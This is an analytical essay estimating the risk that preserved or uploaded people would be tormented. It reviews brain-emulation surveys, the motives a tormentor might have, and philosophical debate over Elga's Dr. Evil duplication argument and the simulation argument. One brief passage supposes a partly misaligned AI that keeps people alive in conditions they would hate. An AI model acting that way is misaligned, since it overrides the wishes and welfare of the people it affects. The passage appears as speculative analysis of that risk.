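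The participant thought that only the 0.7 matters. He argued that if the overall share counted, people would have reason to do absurd things to increase it, such as deliberately forgetting things to merge with their copies in other timelines. He also drew the paradoxical conclusion that declining revival makes any revival that happens more likely to be hostile, because considerate revivers will respect the refusal and only inconsiderate ones will go ahead. Another participant answered that declining would still reduce the number of hostile revivals.

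Suppose that declining leaves 100 revivals out of the million timelines, 90 of them terrible. The risk given revival rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but the overall risk falls from 0.0007 to 0.00009. A forecast of what will happen has to use the overall figure. The case for caring only about the proportion of revivals that are terrible depends on which copies and timelines a person should count as their own, a first-person question that can't be answered by forecasting technology or institutions.

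### Whether anyone can copy a human brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have mapped every connection in the brains of several adult fruit flies. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce some of its behaviours in a simulated body. Researchers have also used large clusters of graphics chips to run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but the neurons were much simplified and the wiring was not copied from any particular person.

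No method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Maps of the connections between neurons mostly lack the molecular detail that would show how strong each connection is. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs, and they think the shortage of data is a more fundamental problem than the hardware. For mammalian brains, the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of communication between chips.

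*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly whose controller has the animal's own wiring built into it. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) obtains behaviour from the wiring of the brain and nerve cord without training the network. In *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body, but coordination needs stand-ins. So the wiring alone already produces some behaviour in a fly, an animal vastly simpler than a human being, but researchers still have to fill gaps by hand.

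The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, mapping a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a map of the mouse brain to take up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. The essay proposes that it could now take about five years and $100 million, by swelling the tissue to make imaging easier, labelling individual neurons with coloured proteins, and using software to check the tracing. Its author, who once found brain emulation absurd, thinks readers may well live to see the first emulation of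 a human brain.

Neuroscientists in general expect whole brain emulation later. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. They invited researchers who publish on the physical traces of memory and people whose work appeared at a computational neuroscience conference. For each of a worm, a mouse and a human, respondents gave the years by which they would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one had been emulated. The median years for 50% confidence were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for the human. For the human, the median years for 10% and 90% confidence were 2075 and 2200.

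Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied, so the survey is limited evidence, although the invitation didn't mention emulation and enthusiasts had no special reason to answer. Only about a tenth of respondents thought that a human emulation had less than a 10% chance of ever being achievable. Their answers suggest that the illustrative 0.1 for feasibility is too low, unless it is the probability of achieving emulation by a date well before 2100.

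### Whether the information survives

A scan of a preserved brain can capture the person only if the brain still contains whatever made them who they were. Some evidence suggests that long-term memory doesn't depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* cites a surgical procedure in which doctors cool patients until electrical activity in the brain temporarily stops, with little effect on long-term memory or personality. *C. elegans* worms that had learned something before being frozen still remembered it after thawing. However, *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, one of whose authors ran the worm experiment, warns that nobody has independently replicated it and that an animal with a few hundred neurons tells us little about mammals.

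Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that a brain preserved first with aldehyde and then with cold would still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, and very few respondents seem to have believed in anything close to the median. The researchers also asked how likely it was that someone could in theory use such a brain to build an emulation that reproduces the animal's memory-based behaviour, with recordings from other members of its species to fill in how the cells work. The median was 40%, and it rose to 62% when respondents could assume recordings from the same animal before its death.

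Respondents had to imagine a technically perfect preservation of a laboratory animal, whereas real patients may go hours without blood flow before preservation. Doctors, who know more about how people die, were less optimistic. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports that 27.9% found it somewhat or very plausible that "preservation could potentially allow for some form of revival in the future", and 47% found it somewhat or very implausible. The doctors also estimated the probability that much of the information behind memory and personality remained in a patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with brain structure intact down to the synapses. *Afterlife*, an article in Formosa Deportiva, gives the median estimate of more than 300 American doctors as 25.5%.

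These medians run from 25.5% to 62%, all far above the illustrative 0.01, and the highest is also above 0.5. But they apply only if the brain has been preserved well, and hardly anyone arranges that. For a person chosen at random, even the low input of 0.01 is probably too high.

Reconstruction from records starts with far less information. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writing style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely invent one. They call such a model a simulation, and reserve "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original because the same causes operate inside it. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could rebuild a dead person from letters, but not a reason to think that what it builds would feel nothing.

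### Who would run the copies

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people from AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take the subject seriously.

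Respondents gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that they will ever be created. The median was 20% for their creation by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The forecasters gave a median of 15% by 2040, compared with 50% among the AI specialists, but there were only seven forecasters, too few to conclude much.

Very little of this concerns uploads. When Caviola and Saad asked what the first digital mind would be, the median estimate was 15% for a brain simulation and 50% for a machine learning system. Respondents thought a brain simulation was more likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected other kinds of AI to have that capacity sooner. A future with many digital minds might therefore include no copies of people.

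There may also be no interest in a mind file. Kaufman gave a 30% chance that nobody would want the information in his brain, and a further 10% that nobody would want to run him once they had it. Someone discussing his post couldn't imagine why anyone would run an upload for longer than a few conversations. That is a good argument about strangers in a distant century, but relatives, historians and companies with contractual duties might have reasons to run one for longer. Even if the wider public had no interest, one person with a reason to want the file could steal it.

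Caviola and Saad asked people to complete the statement "The collective digital mind welfare will (in expectation) be on net" on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). They asked respondents to consider the digital minds that exist ten years after the first one, and to assume that the first was a machine learning system created by 2040. Of the 52 who answered, 20% expected net welfare to be negative, and the median answer was 5, on the positive side of neutral.

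None of the questions reported from these surveys is about torture. The question about net welfare isn't a substitute, because the total could be positive while thousands of minds are in agony, or negative because billions are bored. An estimate of s-risk, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, wouldn't be a substitute either. Astronomical suffering could occur without anyone now alive being uploaded, and someone could torture one upload in a world where almost everyone else is happy.

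### Reasons somebody might have

The probability of torment, given that somebody runs the copy, depends on motive, and here there is argument but hardly any data.

The best reason for a low probability is that many of the bad futures people imagine involve an AI that doesn't care about human beings. Such an AI would gain nothing from reviving them and would more likely use the storage space for something else. If it needed minds for unpleasant work, it could presumably make new ones that don't object to it. This argument is weaker if the AI's makers only partly succeed in giving it their values, so that it cares about people in slightly the wrong way. It might then insist on keeping people alive in conditions they would hate.

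Neglect could also do harm. The reasons Caviola and Saad collected for expecting negative welfare included a lack of legal protection, monotonous work, and users who don't believe the system can feel anything. Someone who runs an upload as a tool could make it miserable for years without wanting to hurt it. Before choosing a probability, a forecaster should decide how bad the misery has to be to count as "lasting torment".

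Whether a torturer needs a particular victim depends on the motive. A sadist can use any mind, including one invented for the purpose, so the risk to a given person depends on how many other victims are available. A punisher wants a specific person or kind of person. Many people would like to see long-dead slaveholders suffer, and a later society might feel the same way about people who ate meat. An extortionist, such as a blackmailer who threatens to torture someone's copies, needs a target who is still around to comply. But a threat that works doesn't need to be carried out, and convincingly faked torture might be just as effective. Extortion therefore adds more to the risk of being tortured at all than to the risk of being tortured for a long time.

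Against all of these stands the cost of computing, which participants in the *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* thread raised. It is a strong consideration while one upload occupies an expensive cluster, since the owners of such machines are mostly companies and governments with other uses for them. It gets weaker as prices fall, for two reasons. Running an upload faster than real time could pack a long experience into a short rental, and more people would be able to afford one. If $N$ people can each run uploads, and each independently has a probability $p$ of torturing one, the chance that at least one of them does is

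$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and there are a million such people (both figures are invented), this is about 63%. The chance that a particular upload reaches someone who would torture it is still tiny if only a few people ever hold a copy. Spreading the technology can therefore make it likely that somebody tortures an upload while most individual risks stay low, but a person's own risk rises as copies of their file spread.

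Some people have also tried to guess who would have the power. One person in an online discussion of cryonics thought that brutal dictators are unlikely to win a race to build advanced AI, because they tend to run unhealthy economies. That may be right, but a dictator could still buy the technology thirty years later. Another person began the same discussion by calling the torture of revived people too absurd to deserve a probability. He withdrew this after reading the replies, though he still had no idea what probability to give it. His uncertainty seems justified, because these arguments make some routes more plausible than others but don't establish whether the input should be 0.001 or 0.05.

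### Whether multiplied steps mislead

A commenter on Kaufman's post pointed out that this kind of analysis "can only go downwards". Each added step lowers the result because its probability is below 1, and anyone who finds a factor too high can split it into smaller ones. *What is the probability of cryonics working?* applies the complaint to Steve Harris's 1989 formula, which has 13 conditions for success. If each condition has a probability of 90%, the product is 25%. At 70% each, it is about 1% (the essay gives 0.1%, evidently a slip). Almost any familiar event would look improbable if one listed enough of its requirements.

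Kaufman replied that splitting a step can also raise its probability, if the details turn out more favourable than expected. He thought they usually don't, because people start out too optimistic. The same essay reports psychological evidence on his side, that people, including experts, tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome that needs several things to go right. But another commenter pointed out that if you can predict which way further detail will move your estimate, you should have moved it already. The temptation in cryonics is to estimate too high, but someone who wants to feel safe from torture can always add steps to bring the estimate down.

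A related mistake is to treat connected events as independent. Merkle gives the example of a list that separately requires civilisation to survive, the cryonics organisation to survive, and somebody to have the money for revivals. If the organisation survives, civilisation has survived too, and the money is probably there, so multiplying three separate probabilities counts much of the same risk several times. Kaufman's conditional wording avoids this only if people remember to raise their later estimates when they assume the earlier steps have succeeded.

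The four-step example shows how large the effect can be. If a separate coin toss decides whether the low or the high input is correct for each step, the overall probability is about 1 in 1,140. If one toss decides all four steps, because a technically advanced and badly governed world makes each of them more likely, the probability is about 1 in 200, even though the inputs and their averages are the same.

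Finally, each chain covers only one route. Revival from storage, theft of a willing upload's file and reconstruction from records each need their own chain. When the probabilities of these routes are small, the total is almost exactly their sum, so three routes at 1 in 10,000 each give nearly 3 in 10,000. Someone who calculates only the cryonics route will underestimate the total.

These are good reasons to use few steps, to estimate each one conditionally, and to check the result against anything known. One commenter checked Kaufman's 86% chance of failure at the freezing stage and objected that real cases go wrong fairly often, but far less often than that. Kaufman answered that part of his 86% covers failures that nobody can detect yet, such as the loss of information at the synapses. The complaints about multiplication are weaker reasons to use another method, because a person who refuses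 to multiply and says "1 in 2" has still estimated the same steps without writing them down.

### Checking the forecast before it is too late

According to Merkle, the proper test of cryonics would be to preserve one group of people, treat a control group conventionally, and count the survivors in each after a century. He expects the control group to do poorly. The test would produce a sound figure, but a hundred years too late for anyone deciding today. The delay is worse for torture, because the event that would settle the question is the one people want to avoid.

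Forecasters have the same trouble with nuclear war, and they partly address it by checking the earlier steps. The median respondent to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues was 90% confident that someone would emulate a worm by 2055, and will have been too confident if no one has. A researcher could also train a mouse in a maze, preserve its brain, emulate it and test whether the emulation can follow the route the mouse learned. Success would raise the estimated probability that the information survives, and repeated failures would lower it, long before anyone tried the procedure on a human. Forecasters can also easily track the costs of scanning and computing each year.

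Early signs may also indicate how digital minds will be treated, such as whether legislators protect them from harm and whether thieves start stealing brain scans. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected moderate public support for basic protections within a decade of the first digital mind. Such warnings are useful because lawmakers and storage companies can act on them, even though a person in storage can't. *What is the probability of cryonics working?* similarly argues against a fixed probability of revival, because much depends on what customers and their organisations do, and the number changes as they act.

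However, this evidence can close only part of the gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million. Experiments can narrow the estimates for feasibility and for survival of the information, which together account for a factor of 400 in that gap. They can do little to narrow the estimate of how likely it is that someone with a working copy of a person will choose to torment it, and being right about worms and mice doesn't show that a forecaster can predict cruelty.

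## The view that reasoning alone can supply a probability

Some philosophers think that reasoning can give a person a probability that they are already a copy, even when observation can't tell them whether they are. On this view, if the person knows how many people are having exactly their present experiences, and what will happen to each of them, they can find the chance that a particular outcome will happen to them by counting. The result is a self-locating credence, a credence about who, where or when one is. Physics doesn't supply this credence (Müller's Restriction A describes this gap), so supporters of the view rely on an indifference principle, which assigns equal credence to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart.

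### A message to Dr. Evil

The best-known argument for counting copies involves torture. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has made an exact duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation, where he has the same experiences and is reading the same message. The Force says it will treat Dup well if he performs the actions of surrendering within ten minutes, and will torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

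Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, so he might ignore the threat to torture his duplicate, Dup. Elga thinks he can't, because the message should make him unsure that he is Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil and Dup both read it, and both remember growing up as an evil mastermind, though only Dr. Evil did. Elga concludes that the reader should be as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender.

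Elga uses the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight, to explain why memory doesn't help. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier awakening, but that is no reason to think it is 1:00, since he would remember none at 2:00 either. People should normally trust their memories, but O'Leary has a specific reason not to trust his here. Similarly, Dr. Evil can rely on his memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but not as evidence that it happened to him.

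The argument concerns someone who may already be the duplicate. Whether a person should expect to become a copy made in the future is a separate question, which depends on personal identity.

### Centred worlds

The reader of the message could know a complete description of Dr. Evil's world, including the battlestation, the replica and both men, without knowing which man he was. Elga uses centred worlds to represent what the reader doesn't know. A centred world $(w, i, t)$ is a possible world $w$ with a marked person $i$ and a marked time $t$. Two centred worlds are "similar" if they share a possible world and the marked people, at the marked times, are in states that feel exactly alike, including what they seem to remember. Elga's principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence.

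Elga's principle applies only to predicaments within the same possible world. Elga rejects as absurd a stronger principle that would give equal credence to all predicaments that feel alike, whichever world they belong to. Under that principle, you would have to think it as likely that you are a brain in a vat, in a world quite unlike this one, as that you are living an ordinary life. Elga's principle doesn't require this, because you may reasonably find such a world very improbable.

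That defence does not help anyone who believes that they share a world with the vats. Elga recalls a story by the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that a program is giving them all the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he is confident that many of the brains feel exactly as he does, the principle implies that he should think he is probably one of them.

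### Deriving one half from a biased coin

Elga doesn't simply assert the principle. He tries to derive it from claims about a coin, using three cases.

In Duplication, researchers copy a man named Al while he sleeps, as he knew they would, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake in states that feel the same. In Toss and Duplication, the researchers also toss a coin during the night that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate however it lands, so the toss shouldn't affect how confident Al is that he is Al.

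In Coma, the researchers toss the coin and make the duplicate as before, but they let only Al wake if the coin landed heads and only the duplicate wake if it landed tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes can therefore conclude that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Elga claims that when Al wakes in Toss and Duplication, his credence in heads should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin overnight. It should stay at 10% if he then learns that he is Al, because the coin had nothing to do with who he is. It should also be 10% if he learns instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

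The algebra is short. Let $a$ be Al's credence that he is Al. By the two claims that nobody in this dispute contests, his credence in "heads and I am Al" is $0.1a$, and his credence in "tails and I am the duplicate" is $0.9(1-a)$. The remaining claim then requires

$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a+0.9(1-a)}=0.1,$$

which is true only if $a=\tfrac{1}{2}$. (Elga's own proof takes a longer route to the same result.) He extends the argument to any pair of similar centred worlds, so a person who knows that there are a million exact duplicates of them should have a credence of only about one in a million that they are the original.

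The argument depends on the claim about learning "heads and Al, or tails and duplicate", which Elga calls controversial. He defends it with Coma, where the person who wakes has learned exactly this. Before going to sleep, Al had a credence of 10% in heads. Elga says that on waking he has neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss, since somebody was going to wake up feeling like this however the coin landed. If Al could simply trust his memories of being Al, he could conclude every time he woke that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate, who is the one who wakes nine times out of ten, would conclude the same thing and be wrong.

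Elga dislikes one consequence of this reasoning, though he doesn't treat it as a refutation. Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message by filling his station with hundreds of brains in vats that feel just as he does, each set up to suffer torture if it surrenders. On reading the message, he should then think that he is probably one of those brains, and refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could answer with thousands of brains that suffer if they don't surrender, and Dr. Evil with millions, so the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race".

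### Whether the derivation is circular

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga makes the kind of mistake that leads people to stay with their first door in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, but many contestants stay because they think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car. The host's action is evidence about where the car is, because he can open either of the other doors if the contestant's door hides the car but must leave the car's door closed if it doesn't.

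*Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* draws the general lesson that a person who learns something also learns that they learned it rather than something else they might have learned. A natural way to apply this to Coma is to ask how likely Al was to receive his information if the coin landed heads and if it landed tails. He receives it after heads only if he is Al, and after tails only if he is the duplicate, so the answer depends on how likely he was to be Al in the first place.

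That is the core of the objection from Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*. They deny that Al's position with respect to the coin is unchanged when he wakes in Coma. He has lost the certainty that he is Al, and he now knows that his identity and the coin go together, so any opinion about one is also an opinion about the other. Let $Pr_A$ be the credence that he is Al with which he wakes in Toss and Duplication, let $Pr_D = 1-Pr_A$ be his credence that he is the duplicate, and let $P_0(H)$ and $P_0(T)$ be the chances of heads and tails. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, says that on learning what he learns in Coma he must multiply his credence in heads by

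$$F=\frac{Pr_A}{P_0(H)\,Pr_A+P_0(T)\,Pr_D}.$$

Suppose Al gives his memories some weight and starts out 90% confident that he is Al. Then $F = 0.9/(0.09+0.09) = 5$, and his credence in heads rises from 10% to 50%. Other starting points give other answers:

| Credence that he is Al | Heads and he is Al | Tails and he is the duplicate | Credence in heads on waking in Coma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10% |
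| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 92% |

Every row is consistent, but only a starting credence of one half leaves heads at 10%. Azhar and colleagues conclude that Elga's reasoning is circular, because his claim about Coma is justified only if Al is already indifferent between being Al and being the duplicate. The second row matches a view that Elga rejects in a footnote. On that view, knowing about the duplication only partly undermines Al's memories, and his credence in heads should end up slightly above 10%.

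They still think indifference is a reasonable principle, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans. But they deny that logic compels him to adopt the principle. Elga replied by email that the argument is not circular if one accepts the claim about Coma as a premise without defending it, provided the claim is credible in its own right and not only to people who already believe in indifference. Elga finds it credible in that way, but they don't. Both sides accept that intelligent people may differ about this.

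Elga's argument is still useful after this exchange, though it is weaker than a proof. If the chance of heads had been one in a million, a person who never doubted their memories would still wake in Coma certain that the coin had landed heads, which is very hard to defend. That counts strongly against being certain that one is the original. It does much less to show that the right credence is exactly one half, because someone who started with a credence of 0.9 in being the original would end up with a credence in heads of only about nine in a million, which doesn't look unreasonable.

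The philosopher Brian Weatherson had objected to Elga's claim on different grounds, which Azhar and colleagues summarise. He distinguishes risky propositions, to which we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertain ones, to which we can't assign anything close to a precise number. The coin toss was risky when Al went to sleep, but in Coma it becomes tied to the question of who he is, which is uncertain, so the coin toss becomes uncertain too. Weatherson suggests that Al should perhaps have a range of credences in heads when he wakes. If Al can say only that his credence in being Al is between 0.1 and 0.9, the formula above puts his credence in heads between about 1% and 50%. Dr. Evil may not need a more precise figure, because even a 10% chance of torture could be enough to make him surrender.

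### Pure and superficial self-location

In *Against Self-Location* (2024), the philosopher Emily Adlam argues that the only rational constraint on Dr. Evil's credence that he is the duplicate is that his credences must obey the rules of probability.

She first separates two kinds of uncertainty that look alike. Someone who wakes without an alarm and doesn't know the time has what she calls superficially self-locating uncertainty. In any one possible world, that person woke at only one time that morning, so the times they are considering belong to different possible worlds. If they find out it is seven o'clock, they also learn something about the world, such as how long a certain person slept. A physical process determined when they woke, and evidence about that process, such as how late they went to bed, can guide their credence.

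Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the candidates belong to the same possible world. Dr. Evil knows everything relevant about both men except which one he is. There are physical facts about Dr. Evil and about Dup, but no physical process determined which of them he is. An outsider can't state the question, since they could only ask whether the man in the battlestation is in the battlestation, which has an obvious answer.

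*Questioning Self-Location*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes seven duplicates who wake up after the original body is destroyed, each with hair a different colour of the rainbow. Until they look in a mirror, none of them knows their own hair colour. Most people would say that each should give a credence of one in seven to each colour. Adlam's view allows this, but it equally allows them to be almost sure that their hair is green.

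Her main argument is that indifference is useful because it tends to match symmetries in the process that produces the outcome. Giving each side of a die a credence of one in six is a guess about how the die falls. It is a good guess if nobody has weighted the die, and rolling it many times can show that the guess was wrong. But no process puts a person into one duplicate or another, so equal credences about duplicates have no symmetry to match, and no experiment could correct them.

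David Builes, a philosopher who defends a principle close to Elga's, argues that the usual reasons for favouring one possibility over another are all absent when the candidates are exact duplicates in the same world. Adlam replies that if there couldn't be any reason on either side, it is more natural to conclude that no particular credence is rationally required than that an equal split is. She distinguishes this from a case where there are reasons on both sides and they happen to balance.

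Another common defence of indifference is that a group of duplicates does better if they all bet according to equal credences than if they all bet some other way. Adlam objects that this counts everyone's winnings equally, which nobody is obliged to do. She imagines five copies, numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, who spend a year in a coma and are fed in proportion to their numbers. On waking, before they can tell how heavy they are, each bets on what their own number is. If they want as many winners as possible, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will be right. But if they care about the copies in proportion to their mass, they should all bet on 10. She concludes that, for practical purposes, a pure self-locating credence only reflects how much a person cares about each copy.

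Adlam also rejects Elga's derivation, but at a different step from Azhar and colleagues. Azhar and colleagues accept that waking in Coma is equivalent to waking in Toss and Duplication and then learning "heads and Al, or tails and duplicate", but they deny that the credence in heads must stay at 10%. Adlam does not dispute that reason fixes a credence in heads in Coma. The uncertainty there is superficial, because only two possibilities remain, they belong to different possible worlds, and a coin decided between them. She denies that this credence carries over to Toss and Duplication. This is a serious drawback, because it means giving up, for cases like this one, the usual assumption that a conditional credence is the credence one should have after learning the condition.

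Adlam's view also seems implausible because it lets a trivial difference between the duplicates determine whether their credences are constrained. Suppose that each of the seven duplicates wakes with a faint ringing in the ears at a slightly different pitch, and that the researchers assigned the pitches by lot. "The duplicate who hears this pitch has green hair" is then an ordinary statement about the world, and because of the lottery its probability is one in seven. Without the ringing, her view permits any credence. Real uploads would start to differ almost as soon as they ran in different surroundings, so ordinary probabilities may cover more of the realistic cases than her argument suggests. She leaves open whether philosophers can recast some scientific uses of self-location as ordinary statements of this kind.

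If she is right about exact duplicates, a person who knows that a torturer holds 999 of the 1,000 people with their present experiences isn't irrational to feel almost sure of being the one who isn't held, or to feel almost sure of being a victim. Elga would insist on a credence of 0.999 in being a victim. Müller's law would give a third answer, because the number of copies makes no difference on his theory.

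### The simulation argument

The simulation argument applies this kind of counting to everybody alive. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) restates his 2003 argument that at least one of three things is true: the human species is very likely to die out before it reaches technological maturity; any civilisation that does reach it is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own history; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If civilisations do mature and run many such simulations, simulated people with experiences like ours will vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Under his Bland Indifference Principle, we should then think we are probably simulated.

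He gives the same answer to people who suggest, as Joe Rogan did in a podcast interview, that we might be early, living before anyone has built the simulations. We might be, but neither simulated nor unsimulated people can tell whether they are early, and if they all guess that they are, nearly all of them are wrong. Adlam would point out that this again judges a guess by how many people in the whole group get it right.

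Reasoning alone supplies only part of the argument. Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.2 in a future where 999 out of every 1,000 people with experiences like ours are simulated, and a credence of 0.8 in futures with no simulated people. If they don't treat the larger number of people as a reason to believe in the crowded future, their credence that they are simulated is 0.2 × 0.999, or just under 0.2. The indifference principle supplies the 0.999, which hardly changes the result. The 0.2 is a forecast about technology and motives, and it has the same difficulties as the forecasts about uploads. Bostrom himself assigns a "substantial probability" to our being in a simulation but usually declines to give a number, partly because it could suggest more precision than he has.

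### Simulated people who are not exact copies

Elga's principle covers only people whose experiences are indistinguishable, and simulations of history would almost never reproduce a real person's experiences that closely. Suppose I am holding a mug with an unusual chip in the rim. Future historians might get the streets and the weather right, but no record of the mug will survive. So on the ordinary account of the future, there will be many simulated people, but none of them will be holding this mug, and I can easily identify myself as the unsimulated person who is.

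This argument looks like a cheat, because a simulated person would be holding some other mug and could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that they weren't simulated. But it still shows that counting the people in a single world isn't enough to support the simulation argument. Adlam notes a related difficulty. Her objection to pure self-location no longer applies once the people being counted have different experiences, but the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people then matters much less, because a person can ask directly how well their own experiences fit with being simulated.

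A defender can repair the argument by comparing possible histories. Suppose there will be one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and a mug with this chip turns up in exactly one of them. Before I look at any mugs, I seem to have no reason to expect it in the unsimulated century rather than in any particular simulated one. So I give equal credence to ten histories, which differ in which century contains the mug. Seeing the mug doesn't favour any of them, since it turns up in all ten, so my credence that I am in the unsimulated century is one in ten.

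The repaired argument gives the same number as counting, but it relies on a different principle, that possible worlds deserve equal credence when they resemble each other closely enough. Elga's principle was supposed to avoid comparing worlds. The resemblance is close when only a mug moves from one century to another. If all the simulated people were going to be six-fingered sea creatures, the defender would have to compare a history in which humans simulate sea creatures with one in which some other species simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate sea creatures. It is much harder to say whether those two histories deserve equal credence, and nobody has a precise rule for how much resemblance is enough.

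It is also questionable whether the argument can rely on what we have learned about computers and physics. It uses those beliefs to predict that there will be simulations, but then gives us reason to doubt that we have ever seen a real computer. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, then simulations are obviously possible and the third part of his claim is true, and that if we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the original reasoning applies. This is a fair defence of the claim that at least one of the three possibilities holds, but it can't show that we are probably simulated. The second case assumes that we aren't, so our credence in it can't count towards the conclusion that we are.

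### Schwarz's case for a negligible prior

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the indifference step in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, a 2026 blog post. He compares the simulation hypothesis to the idea that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow. All our evidence is compatible with that idea, and there are at least as many possible worlds in which the past is a bad guide to the future as worlds in which it is a good one. Yet nobody takes the idea seriously, so a reasonable person must have given such worlds a tiny credence before seeing any evidence. Schwarz thinks that scenarios in which we are simulated should also start with a tiny credence. In those scenarios, either our senses deceive us about nearly everything or, if simulated tables are real tables (as Chalmers argues), there is an extra layer of reality that we have no access to, which he thinks we shouldn't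 posit without need.

He adds that his experiences are rich and orderly, whereas most programs that could generate experiences would generate poor and chaotic ones. He answers the objection that simulators would want rich experiences by saying that the programs might have arisen by chance, and that even if somebody wrote them, we can't justifiably assume anything in advance about what that person wants.

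Schwarz cheerfully admits that his starting point begs the question against somebody who believes that we live in a simulation. He doesn't think we should argue with sceptics on their own ground. But he also offers an argument that doesn't depend on finding simulations far-fetched. It concerns Boltzmann brains, the accidental brains with false memories that Müller also discusses. Let *Physics* stand for what we take ourselves to know about the physical world, and *Boltzmann* for the hypothesis that I am such a brain. By the rules of probability,

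$$P(\textit{Physics})=\frac{P(\textit{Physics}\mid\textit{Boltzmann})\;P(\textit{Boltzmann})}{P(\textit{Boltzmann}\mid\textit{Physics})}.$$

If *Physics* implies that there are many Boltzmann brains with my experiences, indifference makes the denominator large. But *Physics* also includes the claim that we live on a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star, which is false if I am a Boltzmann brain, so the numerator is zero or close to it. We must then give up either our trust in physics or indifference, and Schwarz gives up indifference. He says the simulation argument fails for the same reason, because it uses empirical methods to reach a conclusion that, if true, probably makes those methods unreliable.

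A supporter of Elga can resist part of this by distinguishing statements about the world, such as "there are planets with people on them", from self-locating ones, such as "we live on one". Boltzmann brains cast doubt only on the second kind. If *Physics* contains only the first kind, it is compatible with my being a Boltzmann brain, and the top of the fraction needn't be zero. Schwarz can still ask why a Boltzmann brain should believe any physics, since its apparent memories of experiments would be accidents. That problem is less serious for simulated people if whoever built their world modelled it on the real one, though it isn't obvious that anybody would.

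Schwarz and Elga disagree about how far common sense extends. Elga allows a bias against worlds in which my beliefs are mostly false, but not against being the duplicate in a world that I already believe contains one. Schwarz allows both biases. In an earlier post, Schwarz complained that Elga's principle could leave him very uncertain whether he has hands. But his own rule seems too strong in other cases. If I have just set a machine to make a thousand simulated copies of me that remember setting it, and I know it works, it is hard to believe that I should have only a negligible credence that I am one of them.

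### Infinitely many people

Even people who accept indifference need a definite proportion of simulated people, and there may not be one. In an infinite universe, there may be infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones. If you list two simulated people for each unsimulated one, two-thirds of the list is simulated. But you could also list the same people with two unsimulated people for each simulated one, and never run out of either. Assigning an equal credence to being each person doesn't work either, because infinitely many equal credences add up to more than 1 if they are positive and to 0 if they are zero.

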